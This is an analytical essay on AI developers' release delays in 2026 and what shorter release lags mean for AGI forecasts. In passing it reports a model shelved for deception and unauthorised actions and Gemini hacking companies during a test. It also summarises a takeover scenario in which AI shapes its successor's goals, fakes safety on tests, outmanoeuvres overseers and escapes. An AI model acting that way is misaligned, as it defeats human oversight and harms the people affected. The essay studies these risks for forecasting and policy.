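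OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved it on 28 September over the model's deception and tendency to act beyond its authorisation. OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU. Anthropic had launched a strong competitor, Claude Opus 5.5, six days earlier. A delay under that competition is better evidence of caution than a delay when no rival had just released a model.

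However, OpenAI's customers still had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old, so they were missing an update rather than a new generation. Ordinary quality control could also have led to the same decision, because an agent that ignores the limits of its task is a bad product. By late October, Mowshowitz was looking ahead to version 6.2, so 6.1 may never come out, as happened with Gemini 3.5 Pro.

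### Google's 13 days

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it first to selected cyber defenders. Kavukcuoglu presented it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence, and opened it to everyone thirteen days later.

If a model can find security flaws, it makes sense to give defenders early access so they can fix some of them before attackers get the same tool. Argon's defenders had about a fifth of the 63 days that Anthropic's partners had with Mythos Preview before the public got Fable 5. Google also said from the start that a wider release would come soon, and never suggested that this depended on what the defenders found.

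Google's next model, Carbon, also went to selected testers about two weeks early. Two similar waits in a row look more like a routine part of a launch than a one-off decision to hold a model back. The wait is still a small step towards caution, because a year earlier Google put Gemini 3 into Search on the day of its release.

Google had reasons for caution that autumn. On 18 September, 12 days before announcing Argon, it disclosed that Gemini had hacked into three companies in May during a test of its hacking skills. KTVU reported that the disclosure followed a Wall Street Journal inquiry. But Google was also behind its competitors. It hadn't released a flagship model for nearly eight months, and Mowshowitz thought in late October that Argon was almost certainly no match for Opus 5.5. A company catching up gains little by holding a model back, since customers can already buy something better.

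Three more Gemini 4 models followed Argon in just over five weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan source hostile to Anthropic's proposals, reports Google's claim that the last of them, Neon, ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. That prospect was Anthropic's main reason for wanting the industry to slow down, but it evidently didn't stop Google from releasing models.

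### Anthropic's November delays

On 30 November Dario Amodei published an essay that disclosed several delays, which news reports often conflated. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage on releases in full, but mistakenly applies the six-week delay to the release of a finished model rather than to the training of the next one.

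| Measure | Stated reason | Length | Effect on the release lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models paused | Misuse classifiers not good enough | Until they improve | Lengthens it |
| One model's internal deployment limited | More testing, stronger monitoring and controls | Not stated | Lengthens it only if release has to wait for internal use |
| Next model's pretraining moved from November to January | Security of the model's parameters, and alignment | At least six weeks | None, because completion and release both move |
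| New models kept out of research on their successors | A first step towards a speed limit on self-improvement | 14 days | None |

Misuse classifiers are programs that look for harmful requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, and block them or send them to a weaker model. Alignment means making a model behave as people want. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

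Only the pause in general release clearly counts as deployment caution, and it had probably been short at the time of the essay. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches, so the pause was at most three weeks old unless Anthropic doesn't count those updates as new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also reports that the company had kept updating its top models in the preceding months. Anthropic had gone 48 days without a major release before 9 November, so nobody outside the company could have detected a three-week pause from the release dates alone.

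The postponed training run is the more unusual step. A company that holds back a finished model can still use it internally, including for research, but postponing a training run delays the company's own progress as well as the public's access.

The 14-day wait also slows the company's own progress slightly. It applies to each model that advances the frontier, but safety, alignment and security work are exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. If a company trains such a model every 91 days, a 14-day wait keeps each one out of capability research for about 15% of the time until the next arrives. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would raise that share to between 66% and 99%. With a 90-day wait, the next model would arrive a day after researchers could start using the current one for capability work. They could keep using the previous model while they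 waited, so they would lose only the improvement from one model to the next.

### How much the delays cost

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of caution. According to Tech Trenches, he had written on X in October that holding Mythos back from February to June probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months.

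Anthropic did lose momentum afterwards. Its revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 45% in the third, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. But growth of 145% in three months was unlikely to last in any case. Mowshowitz also attributes the weaker quarter to other causes, including customers' dislike of several Opus models, problems with how long Fable keeps users' data, and perhaps a seasonal dip in demand.

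Amodei's figure also covers more than voluntary waiting, because Anthropic would have needed some of the 105 days for testing even if it had not chosen to hold the model back. If an ordinary model takes about six weeks to go from first staff use to launch, caution accounts for the other nine weeks. Anthropic gave up some of its commercial lead, but its staff had Mythos Preview the whole time, so its research lead may not have shrunk by the same amount.

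Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, and between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead over Chinese models, which Amodei puts at six to 12 months at most. These fractions assume that rivals don't slow down while Anthropic waits, and that the time spent on security brings no benefit to the next model.

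Anthropic's finances also make delaying a release expensive. More than 80% of its revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reported, citing the company's IPO prospectus. If the same share applied to the third quarter, when revenue was $16.8 billion, new models brought in about $13.4 billion, or about $6 billion every six weeks. Most of that revenue would continue during a short delay, since customers could keep using the model they have. If one in ten customers switched to a rival, and those customers spent an average amount, a six-week delay would cost about $600 million, though that is less than 4% of the quarter's revenue.

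The company has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay for whether or not it is training a model. During a delay, it can use some of that capacity to serve customers or run smaller experiments, but the money buys less progress on the next model than it would have without the delay.

Anthropic's share price is little help in judging the cost of the delay. The shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay, which Tech Trenches takes to mean that the market didn't see six weeks as a loss. But the blog also notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day because Anthropic was joining a major index. Investors had also had a month to read about the training delay in the prospectus and may already have allowed for it.

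### Whether anyone can check the dates

A release delay ends publicly when the model goes on sale, but a postponed training run leaves no such public trace. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule for the next model or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough to go ahead.

The best evidence that the delay is real comes from the prospectus of 26 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), drawing on a Reuters report, says that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to protect the model's parameters and its intellectual property from theft. This is probably the delay that Amodei described five weeks later. Because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, even Tech Trenches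 accepts that Anthropic moved something.

Anthropic's prospectus is weaker evidence about how much delays hurt the company. It warned that delays in training could postpone revenue and leave Anthropic behind its competitors. This shows that the harm could be serious, but companies list every risk they can think of, because a warning protects them if investors later sue. Anthropic's list ran to about 94 pages, and a lawyer would have included the same warning if the harm were merely possible.

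Outside evaluators could check the rest. Johnson reports that Anthropic has already given some, including METR and SecureBio, the same kind of access as employees. With that access, they could confirm when training starts or look up which jobs used a new model during its first 14 days. Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge whether a piece of work counts as safety research, but according to Tech Trenches it contains no promise that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of them. Anthropic could answer most of the objection by asking its evaluators to report when training starts and which jobs use the model in those 14 days.

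### Commercial motives

Some critics think Anthropic talks about danger when it has something to sell. The blog Tech Trenches points out that the November essay came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and that the company launched Opus 5.5 10 days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down. It admits that it can't prove anyone planned the timing.

The coincidences are weaker evidence than they look, because Anthropic had so many launches and financial events that autumn. It released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, filed its prospectus on 26 October, released two more models on 9 November and listed its shares on 19 November. Of the 80 days from the first essay to the second, 69 fell within 11 days of one of those events, so an essay published on a random day would probably have looked just as well timed.

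The stated reasons for the delay fit a commercial motive better than its timing does. Protecting a model's parameters from theft keeps them away from criminals and hostile governments, but it also protects the most valuable thing Anthropic owns. The company would want that protection even if it cared nothing about public safety, so its decision to delay training to get it is weak evidence of which motive mattered more.

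Amodei's theory of a "Race to the Top" is that careful practices attract good staff and customers, which pushes other companies to copy them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. If this works, the staff and customers a company gains make up for some of what it loses by being cautious, and other companies can become more cautious out of self-interest.

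Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice because they think they should, and that rivals would then overestimate how much it matters. He also objects that Anthropic influences other companies more when it is ahead, so the strategy gives it a reason to race for the lead and gives its rivals a reason to race too. In his view, Anthropic sometimes makes a short-term sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, likewise credits the company with bold stands that required substantial sacrifice but finds other decisions deeply disappointing.

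Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that laws for frontier developers, like those Amodei wants, let established companies write the rules and shut out everyone else, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion from its share sale and could easily afford government tests and a long wait. A newcomer would find these harder to afford, though the laws would affect it only once its models were close to the frontier.

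Tech Trenches adds that a draft bill Anthropic had promoted privately leaked in October. It also says the draft was much gentler on developers than Amodei's essay and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would revise the language on state laws, and the essay says that states should generally be free to go further than a federal law. The episode is a fair reason to judge the company by the bills it supports, but it isn't evidence about whether the delays happened.

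A company's motive for delaying a model matters to a forecast mainly because it helps predict what the company will do next. A delay for publicity should end when the publicity does, while a delay to protect the company's own property should last until the security work is finished, whether its leaders are sincere or cynical.

### Did the companies act together?

If several developers slow down at once, each loses fewer customers by waiting. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and some of his rivals at other leading companies agreed. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement between competing developers, but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI said in a statement that it would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than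 people) than lose control of it, and asked other leading developers to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that the statement contained no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

The companies' actions were less coordinated than their statements. They delayed models at different times, and at least one of them was always selling a new model. Anthropic had just launched Opus 5.5 when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Google released Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon in the same month that Anthropic disclosed its pause. The summer's incidents gave the companies a common cause for concern, which is enough to explain why several of them became more careful in the same few months without any agreement.

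Without an agreement, a cautious company has no assurance that others will wait, which is a reason to expect short delays. But OpenAI and Anthropic each held models back while competitors were launching theirs, so their caution in those cases didn't depend on every other company waiting too.

### Is the shorter wait still permanent?

In 2026, Anthropic kept its best model from the public for more than three months, and OpenAI cancelled a launch a few weeks before it was due. Even if ChatGPT made companies permanently less cautious, competition does not force every developer to release every model as soon as it works.

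A weaker version of the claim holds up well. Most models still reached the public quickly, including Google's four Gemini 4 models and several that Anthropic released in the same months it issued its warnings. The longest completed delay was about a sixth as long as LaMDA's, though the two open-ended cases could turn out longer.

The reasons for waiting have also changed, which could make delays grow. In 2021, Google worried about a chatbot that made things up. Such faults became less embarrassing as the models improved and the public got used to them. Developers in 2026 worried about models that break into computer systems or exceed their instructions. Better models are better at hacking, and public familiarity doesn't make a successful attack less harmful. If expected harm keeps rising with capability, it could outweigh the pressure to release models before rivals do.

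But companies have avoided some of those waits by releasing models with their most dangerous abilities restricted, as they did with Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. This let the developers start earning money from everything else the models could do. The better this approach works, the less useful release dates are as a measure of caution, because a developer could launch every model within a month of finishing it and still keep the hacking functions from the public for years.

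Anthropic's own plans also limit how long it can wait. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic believes that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research, and that slowing frontier development has to be a joint effort. A company in that position can delay a training run by six weeks, but is much less likely to accept a year's delay on its own.

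A law could make longer waits last because it would delay rivals too. Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified agency could extend the wait beyond 60 to 90 days, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as sales. Political conditions for such a law had improved by the end of 2026. Johnson reports that Democrats had won the House of Representatives after a campaign shaped partly by anger about AI, and that the party's House leader had said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority. However, Amodei's essay included no bill text for the speed limit and named no sponsor, according to Tech Trenches.

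The companies could also accept the autumn's delays more easily because they had something recent to sell. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Google had launched Gemini 3.8 Flash four weeks before announcing Argon, and Anthropic had updated Fable three weeks before disclosing its pause. By contrast, until Google released Bard, it had no chatbot on general release to compete with ChatGPT.

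## What a shorter release lag does to AI timelines

A shorter release lag lets the public use a new AI system sooner, but it doesn't necessarily mean the company builds the system sooner. Cutting the lag from 18 months to 3.5 brings public access forward by 14.5 months, which is small compared with a forecast of several decades. The shorter lag doesn't directly change a forecast of what AI companies will be doing internally, although early release may affect how fast they build the next model.

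### How much of the wait for ChatGPT was caution?

ChatGPT came out about 65 months after Google researchers published the transformer. If Google could have released its chatbot LaMDA when it announced it in May 2021, caution delayed public access by at most 18 of those months, or 28%. Counting from the announcement of Meena, an earlier Google chatbot, in January 2020 raises the limit to 34 months, or 52%. Google announced neither chatbot in the first 31 months, so caution about releasing them can't explain that part of the wait.

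These figures are upper bounds on the delay caused by caution, because they include every month after the announcement. Google also had to finish engineering work, consider a large computing bill and protect its search advertising. Meena was far smaller than LaMDA, so releasing it in 2020 would not have given the public anything like ChatGPT. And one company's caution can delay public access only until another company releases something comparable.

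The 18-month figure may understate LaMDA's release lag, since LaMDA already worked in some form in 2020, but the 34-month figure includes that earlier period.

### Comparing the saving with two forecasts

In 2022 a forecaster might have expected companies to hold every new model for 18 months, and might now expect 3.5 months, which is how long the public waited for a Mythos-class model. That change moves each forecast release date 14.5 months earlier. The shift doesn't grow with the number of models, because developers keep building while they hold a finished one. If a company finishes one model a year and holds each for 18 months, the tenth comes out 18 months late, not 15 years.

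In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050.

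Assuming AGI arrives this century, the experts put a 50% chance on it arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The 2050 date was 24 years away, so 14.5 months is about 5% of the wait. Moving their whole forecast 14.5 months earlier would raise the chance of AGI by 2050 from 50% to about 52%. Including the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100 would push the median into the late 2050s, making 14.5 months an even smaller share of the wait.

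Even this probably overstates the correction. The experts answered more than three years after ChatGPT's release, and most had presumably noticed that companies now release models quickly. Subtracting 14.5 months from their forecast would then count the change twice.

The other forecast is much shorter. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a median of mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland gave mid-2030. A shorter release lag should take nothing off these forecasts, because a company can replace its programmers with a model that it never sells. Subtracting 14.5 months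 would wrongly remove more than half of the wait in Kokotajlo's forecast and 29% of the wait in Lifland's, counting from the update's publication.

The lag would matter if the question were when anyone can buy an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median would then be about the end of 2029 with the old lag and autumn 2028 with the new one. Each lag can simply be added here because it is a fixed number, but medians of uncertain delays can't be added this way. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that his medians for an automated coder and for AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental work were three years apart, while his median for the time between the two was only 1.25 years. Either stage could take very long, which pushes the later median further out. For the same reason, adding a typical release lag to a median capability date can give a date that is too early.

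Disagreements about the technology can move these dates just as far. The AI Futures Project, replying to a reader, explained how Kokotajlo's forecast differs from Lifland's. Both start from the length of the tasks that models can complete. If that length doubles every 4.5 months instead of every 4, Kokotajlo's date moves from June to October 2028. If he also adopted Lifland's stricter view of how long the tasks must be, the date would move to December 2029. This second change adds 14 months, almost exactly as much as the shorter release lag moves the dates.

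### What the forecast is about

| What the forecaster predicts | Example | Direct effect of cutting the lag from 18 to 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Some developer has the capability | AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work | None |
| A company uses it for AI research | Automated coder | None |
| It changes the economy | Transformative AI | Up to 14.5 months earlier |

The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question defines AGI as a system that is already on sale, among other requirements. A company could therefore have AGI for a year before the panel could agree that it exists, so the forecast depends on release lag as well as capability.

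The wording also determines whether a forecast allows for deliberate delay. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) clarified that their dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. They had previously left this vague, and some of them had been using assumptions that differed from their published notes. Anyone who expects governments or companies to slow AI development has to add that delay to the forecast dates.

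We can't infer the date of economic change directly from the date when AI research is automated. METR (2025), which reports a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters, describes serious disagreement on this point. Some people expect automated research to transform the economy, while others doubt the effects would be that dramatic.

Some of the panel's experts also appear to expect AI to change the economy enormously without reaching AGI as the survey defines it. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least on the scale of agriculture's. Their median answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance of it by 2039. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is an average and the second combines medians.

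The shorter lag also brings economic effects forward by at most 14.5 months, because customers can prepare while they wait. Suppose an insurer needs two years to reorganise its work around AI and starts now with an existing model. A developer will finish a much better model in six months. The insurer can buy it after 9.5 months if the release lag is 3.5 months, or after 24 months if the lag is 18 months. Either way, the insurer won't be ready to make full use of the model until month 24, so the earlier release doesn't bring full use forward.

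### How early release changes the next model

The clearest way an early release can speed up later models is by bringing in revenue. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. Across leading developers, Lifland and colleagues found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index, about a year's progress. If a company's public models were 14.5 months further behind, they would score about 18 points lower, and by the same relationship the company would earn roughly a sixteenth of the revenue.

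That is too pessimistic if all developers share the delay, because customers would have nothing better to buy. The relationship also leaves out profit margins and how much computing power companies set aside for customers. Companies can also raise money from investors before they have anything to sell. But a single company that fell so far behind its rivals would find it much harder to pay for its next training run.

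Selling a model also takes computing power away from research. In a made-up example, one company uses all its computing power for research and never adds more. Another uses 40% of its computing power to serve customers, and the income lets it expand that computing power by 60% a year.

| Year | Research capacity, no customers | Total capacity, with customers | Research capacity, with customers |
|---|---|---|---|
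| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 160 | 96 |
| 3 | 100 | 256 | 154 |

The company with customers does less research in each of the first two years, but by the end of the third it has done slightly more in total. So early release is more likely to bring forward a capability that is many years away than one that is a year away. A developer that expects to automate its research within months has less reason to care about revenue three years from now.

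A release also helps rivals, who can use the model in their own research or train their models on its outputs (distillation). *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. This implies that Chinese developers on their own would move at a third to two-thirds of the American pace. Release accounts for only some of the difference, because part of it comes from ideas that they copy or steal.

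Helping followers doesn't necessarily change when the first developer reaches a capability. If the leader would get there in 2030 and distillation moves a follower's date from 2032 to 2031, the first date is still 2030. But distillation can speed up the leader by making the race closer, and it can bring forward public access if the follower sells a capability that the leader keeps to itself.

Early release could also slow AI development by leading to earlier regulation. Kwon and Casper point out that a released model produces evidence that an internal one doesn't, including users' complaints, press coverage and independent research. But the public learned of the break-ins of summer 2026 from company disclosures and journalists, not from using the models.

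Because of these effects, early release could bring powerful AI forward by more than 14.5 months, or delay it. Revenue and distillation probably outweighed regulation in the first years after ChatGPT, when few binding rules applied to frontier models. That could change if governments adopt the kind of limits on development that Amodei and others now propose.

### The case against delaying release alone

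Holding back a finished model looks like a way to buy time for safety. In the AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment*, the author, who writes in a personal capacity, argues that it may do the opposite unless the company also slows development and its own use of the model. The argument starts from a simplified account of how AI might take over:

1. A company uses a model internally for AI research, and the model helps to build a more capable successor.
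2. The company releases the successor. If the successor has both the goal of taking control and the ability to do so, it does. If not, the company uses it for research and the cycle begins again.

A safety check at the release that precedes a disaster would come too late, because the model that did the research would already have shaped its successor's goals. In *AI 2027*, a system called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, which doesn't share its makers' goals. A descendant of Agent-5 kills off humanity in 2030, but the company and the government already defer to Agent-5 by December 2027, so a check just before the killing would come far too late.

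The author also doubts that a company could keep such a system from the public indefinitely. The system might pass its tests by pretending to be safe, outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to hold it back, escape, or be stolen. Competitors might also force the company to release it. Meanwhile, the delay leaves the public and most officials with an outdated idea of what AI can do, and gives a few people sole use of the best models. Giving selected partners access avoids only some of these problems.

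The first step in the argument is simple arithmetic. The table uses an assumed rate of progress of 15 points a year and an assumed normal release lag of 3.5 months.

| What the company delays by six months | Capability arrives | Public gets it | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | On time | On time | 4.4 points |
| Release only | On time | Six months late | 11.9 points |
| Training | Six months late | Six months late | 4.4 points |

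If the internal models also doubled the pace of research, the gap in the second row would be nearly 24 points. The table ignores lost revenue, though. Holding back a release can slow development a little, because the company earns less and rivals have no new model to learn from. The author accepts the point about rivals and calls faster AI research plausibly the biggest drawback of public release.

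Whether a wider gap does more harm than good depends on which danger is more urgent. A delay gives defenders time to fix software before criminals get a better hacking tool, as it did with Mythos Preview. The author thinks delays probably reduce misuse in the short term, have unclear effects over one to five years, and probably do harm in the long run, partly because society would be unprepared for a sudden jump in public capability. The author would still have released Mythos soon after training, judging that it posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe. By that standard, the risk of a wave of cyberattacks might not justify holding a model back, since the attacks could do serious damage without being a global catastrophe.

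The argument also fits future models better than those of 2026. It depends on AI doing much of the research that shapes its successors, and the speed-up that Anthropic reported in June was still modest. The author lists the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 among the rules that could widen the gap, but they seem to have had little effect on release dates so far.

Bostrom (2026), who co-created the 2013 race model, reaches nearly the opposite recommendation by asking what would be best for people alive today. He finds that, because they will all die otherwise, even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting for what superintelligence might do for them. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best course is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). A pause at that point creates the gap that the AI Futures Project's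 author warns about. The plan is good only if people can still control the system while they study it, and Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### Delays that postpone the capability itself

Anthropic's training delay and its 14-day wait before using new models for research slightly postponed later capabilities, which a late release does not do. The AI Futures Project has proposed much longer delays. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group's essay *AI 2040* called for slowing research to put off superintelligence until 2040.

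Lifland and colleagues start their proposals for the United States with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. A pause is fairly easy to enforce, but companies could spend it preparing training data and finding ways to run their models more cheaply, which would let them move faster once it ended.

A longer-lasting option would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, most of which they would have to publish. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Release would then slow AI progress, because companies would keep their income but lose most of the computing power they need to develop better models. They would also have to agree not to train on customers' data, because otherwise serving customers could help them improve the next model.

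Another option is to ban companies from using any model for AI research until nine months after it finishes training. With a release lag of 3.5 months, the public would have each model 5.5 months before the company's own researchers could use it for AI research. Lifland and colleagues call this a "negative internal-public gap", although the company could still have a better model for other work. The rule would slow progress most once AI was doing much of the research. If AI turned out to be little help, the rule would do companies little harm, so people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself have less reason to oppose it.

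All of these would hurt developers far more than a late release does, and foreign competition limits how long they could last. Lifland and colleagues think the United States could slow down alone for about a year before China caught up, while an international agreement could allow a slowdown of several years or even decades. Even a one-year slowdown is nearly as long as the 14.5 months by which the release lag has shortened, and it would delay the capability as well as public access to it.

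### Slow adoption

Even if developers are no longer cautious, transformative AI could still take decades, because customers may be slow to use what developers release. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treat inventing AI methods, building products and spreading those products through the economy as separate stages, each with its own limits on speed. They think the limits on the last stage would keep economic change gradual even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

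Their main precedent is electricity, which barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained their workers. Cutting 14.5 months from a 40-year process would shorten it by 3%.

Users can also have good reasons for caution. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on a review of about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behavior, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods, because newer ones are harder to understand and test. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor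 had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already suspected.

Deployment caution refers only to developers' decisions, but a hospital can also delay a model's effects by refusing to buy it. ChatGPT changed hospitals' incentives much less than Google's. A hospital that adopts AI a year after its competitors probably loses few patients to them, and it could be sued if the software fails.

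In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. If that share doubled every year, it would pass 50% in just under four years from the higher estimate and in six to seven years from the lower one. Uncertainty about how much people were already using AI therefore shifts the date by almost three years, more than twice the 14.5 months saved by the shorter release lag.

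Spending has grown enormously since then, as seen in Claude Code's sales, but how much more work people get done is harder to measure. Estimates differ widely even for programmers, who took up AI early. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at four times, though they may well have overestimated it. Kokotajlo guesses that the speed-up at AI companies is two times.

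The AI Futures Project replies that precedents like electricity will stop applying. Its *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself, and that the resulting systems will overcome the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe. This self-improvement needs only one early adopter, the company that builds the AI, which doesn't have to wait for hospitals or insurers to reorganise. In *AI 2027*, Lifland told AXRP, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence in about a year. AI systems then build robots that build more robots, and countries that refuse to let AI run this expansion fall behind those that allow it.

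Narayanan and Kapoor reject such a fast takeoff, but their essay sets out a worldview and doesn't try to answer every argument for a fast takeoff. Their best counterargument is that some knowledge comes only from acting in the world. Drug trials take time however clever the researcher is, and society limits experiments on people for good reasons. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of learning from real roads had to be safe. This is a good reason to expect slow change in medicine and transport, but a weaker reason to expect slow AI research, which mostly happens on computers that the developers control.

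The reply also depends on a forecast that its supporters keep revising. Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AGI from 2028 to about 2030 in the months after *AI 2027* came out, and in April 2026 he moved it about a year and a half earlier. Each revision was larger than all the time saved by a shorter release lag. Both sides could also be right about different things, since AI companies might automate most of their research by 2030 while hospitals, courts and factories are still working out how to use models they bought years before.
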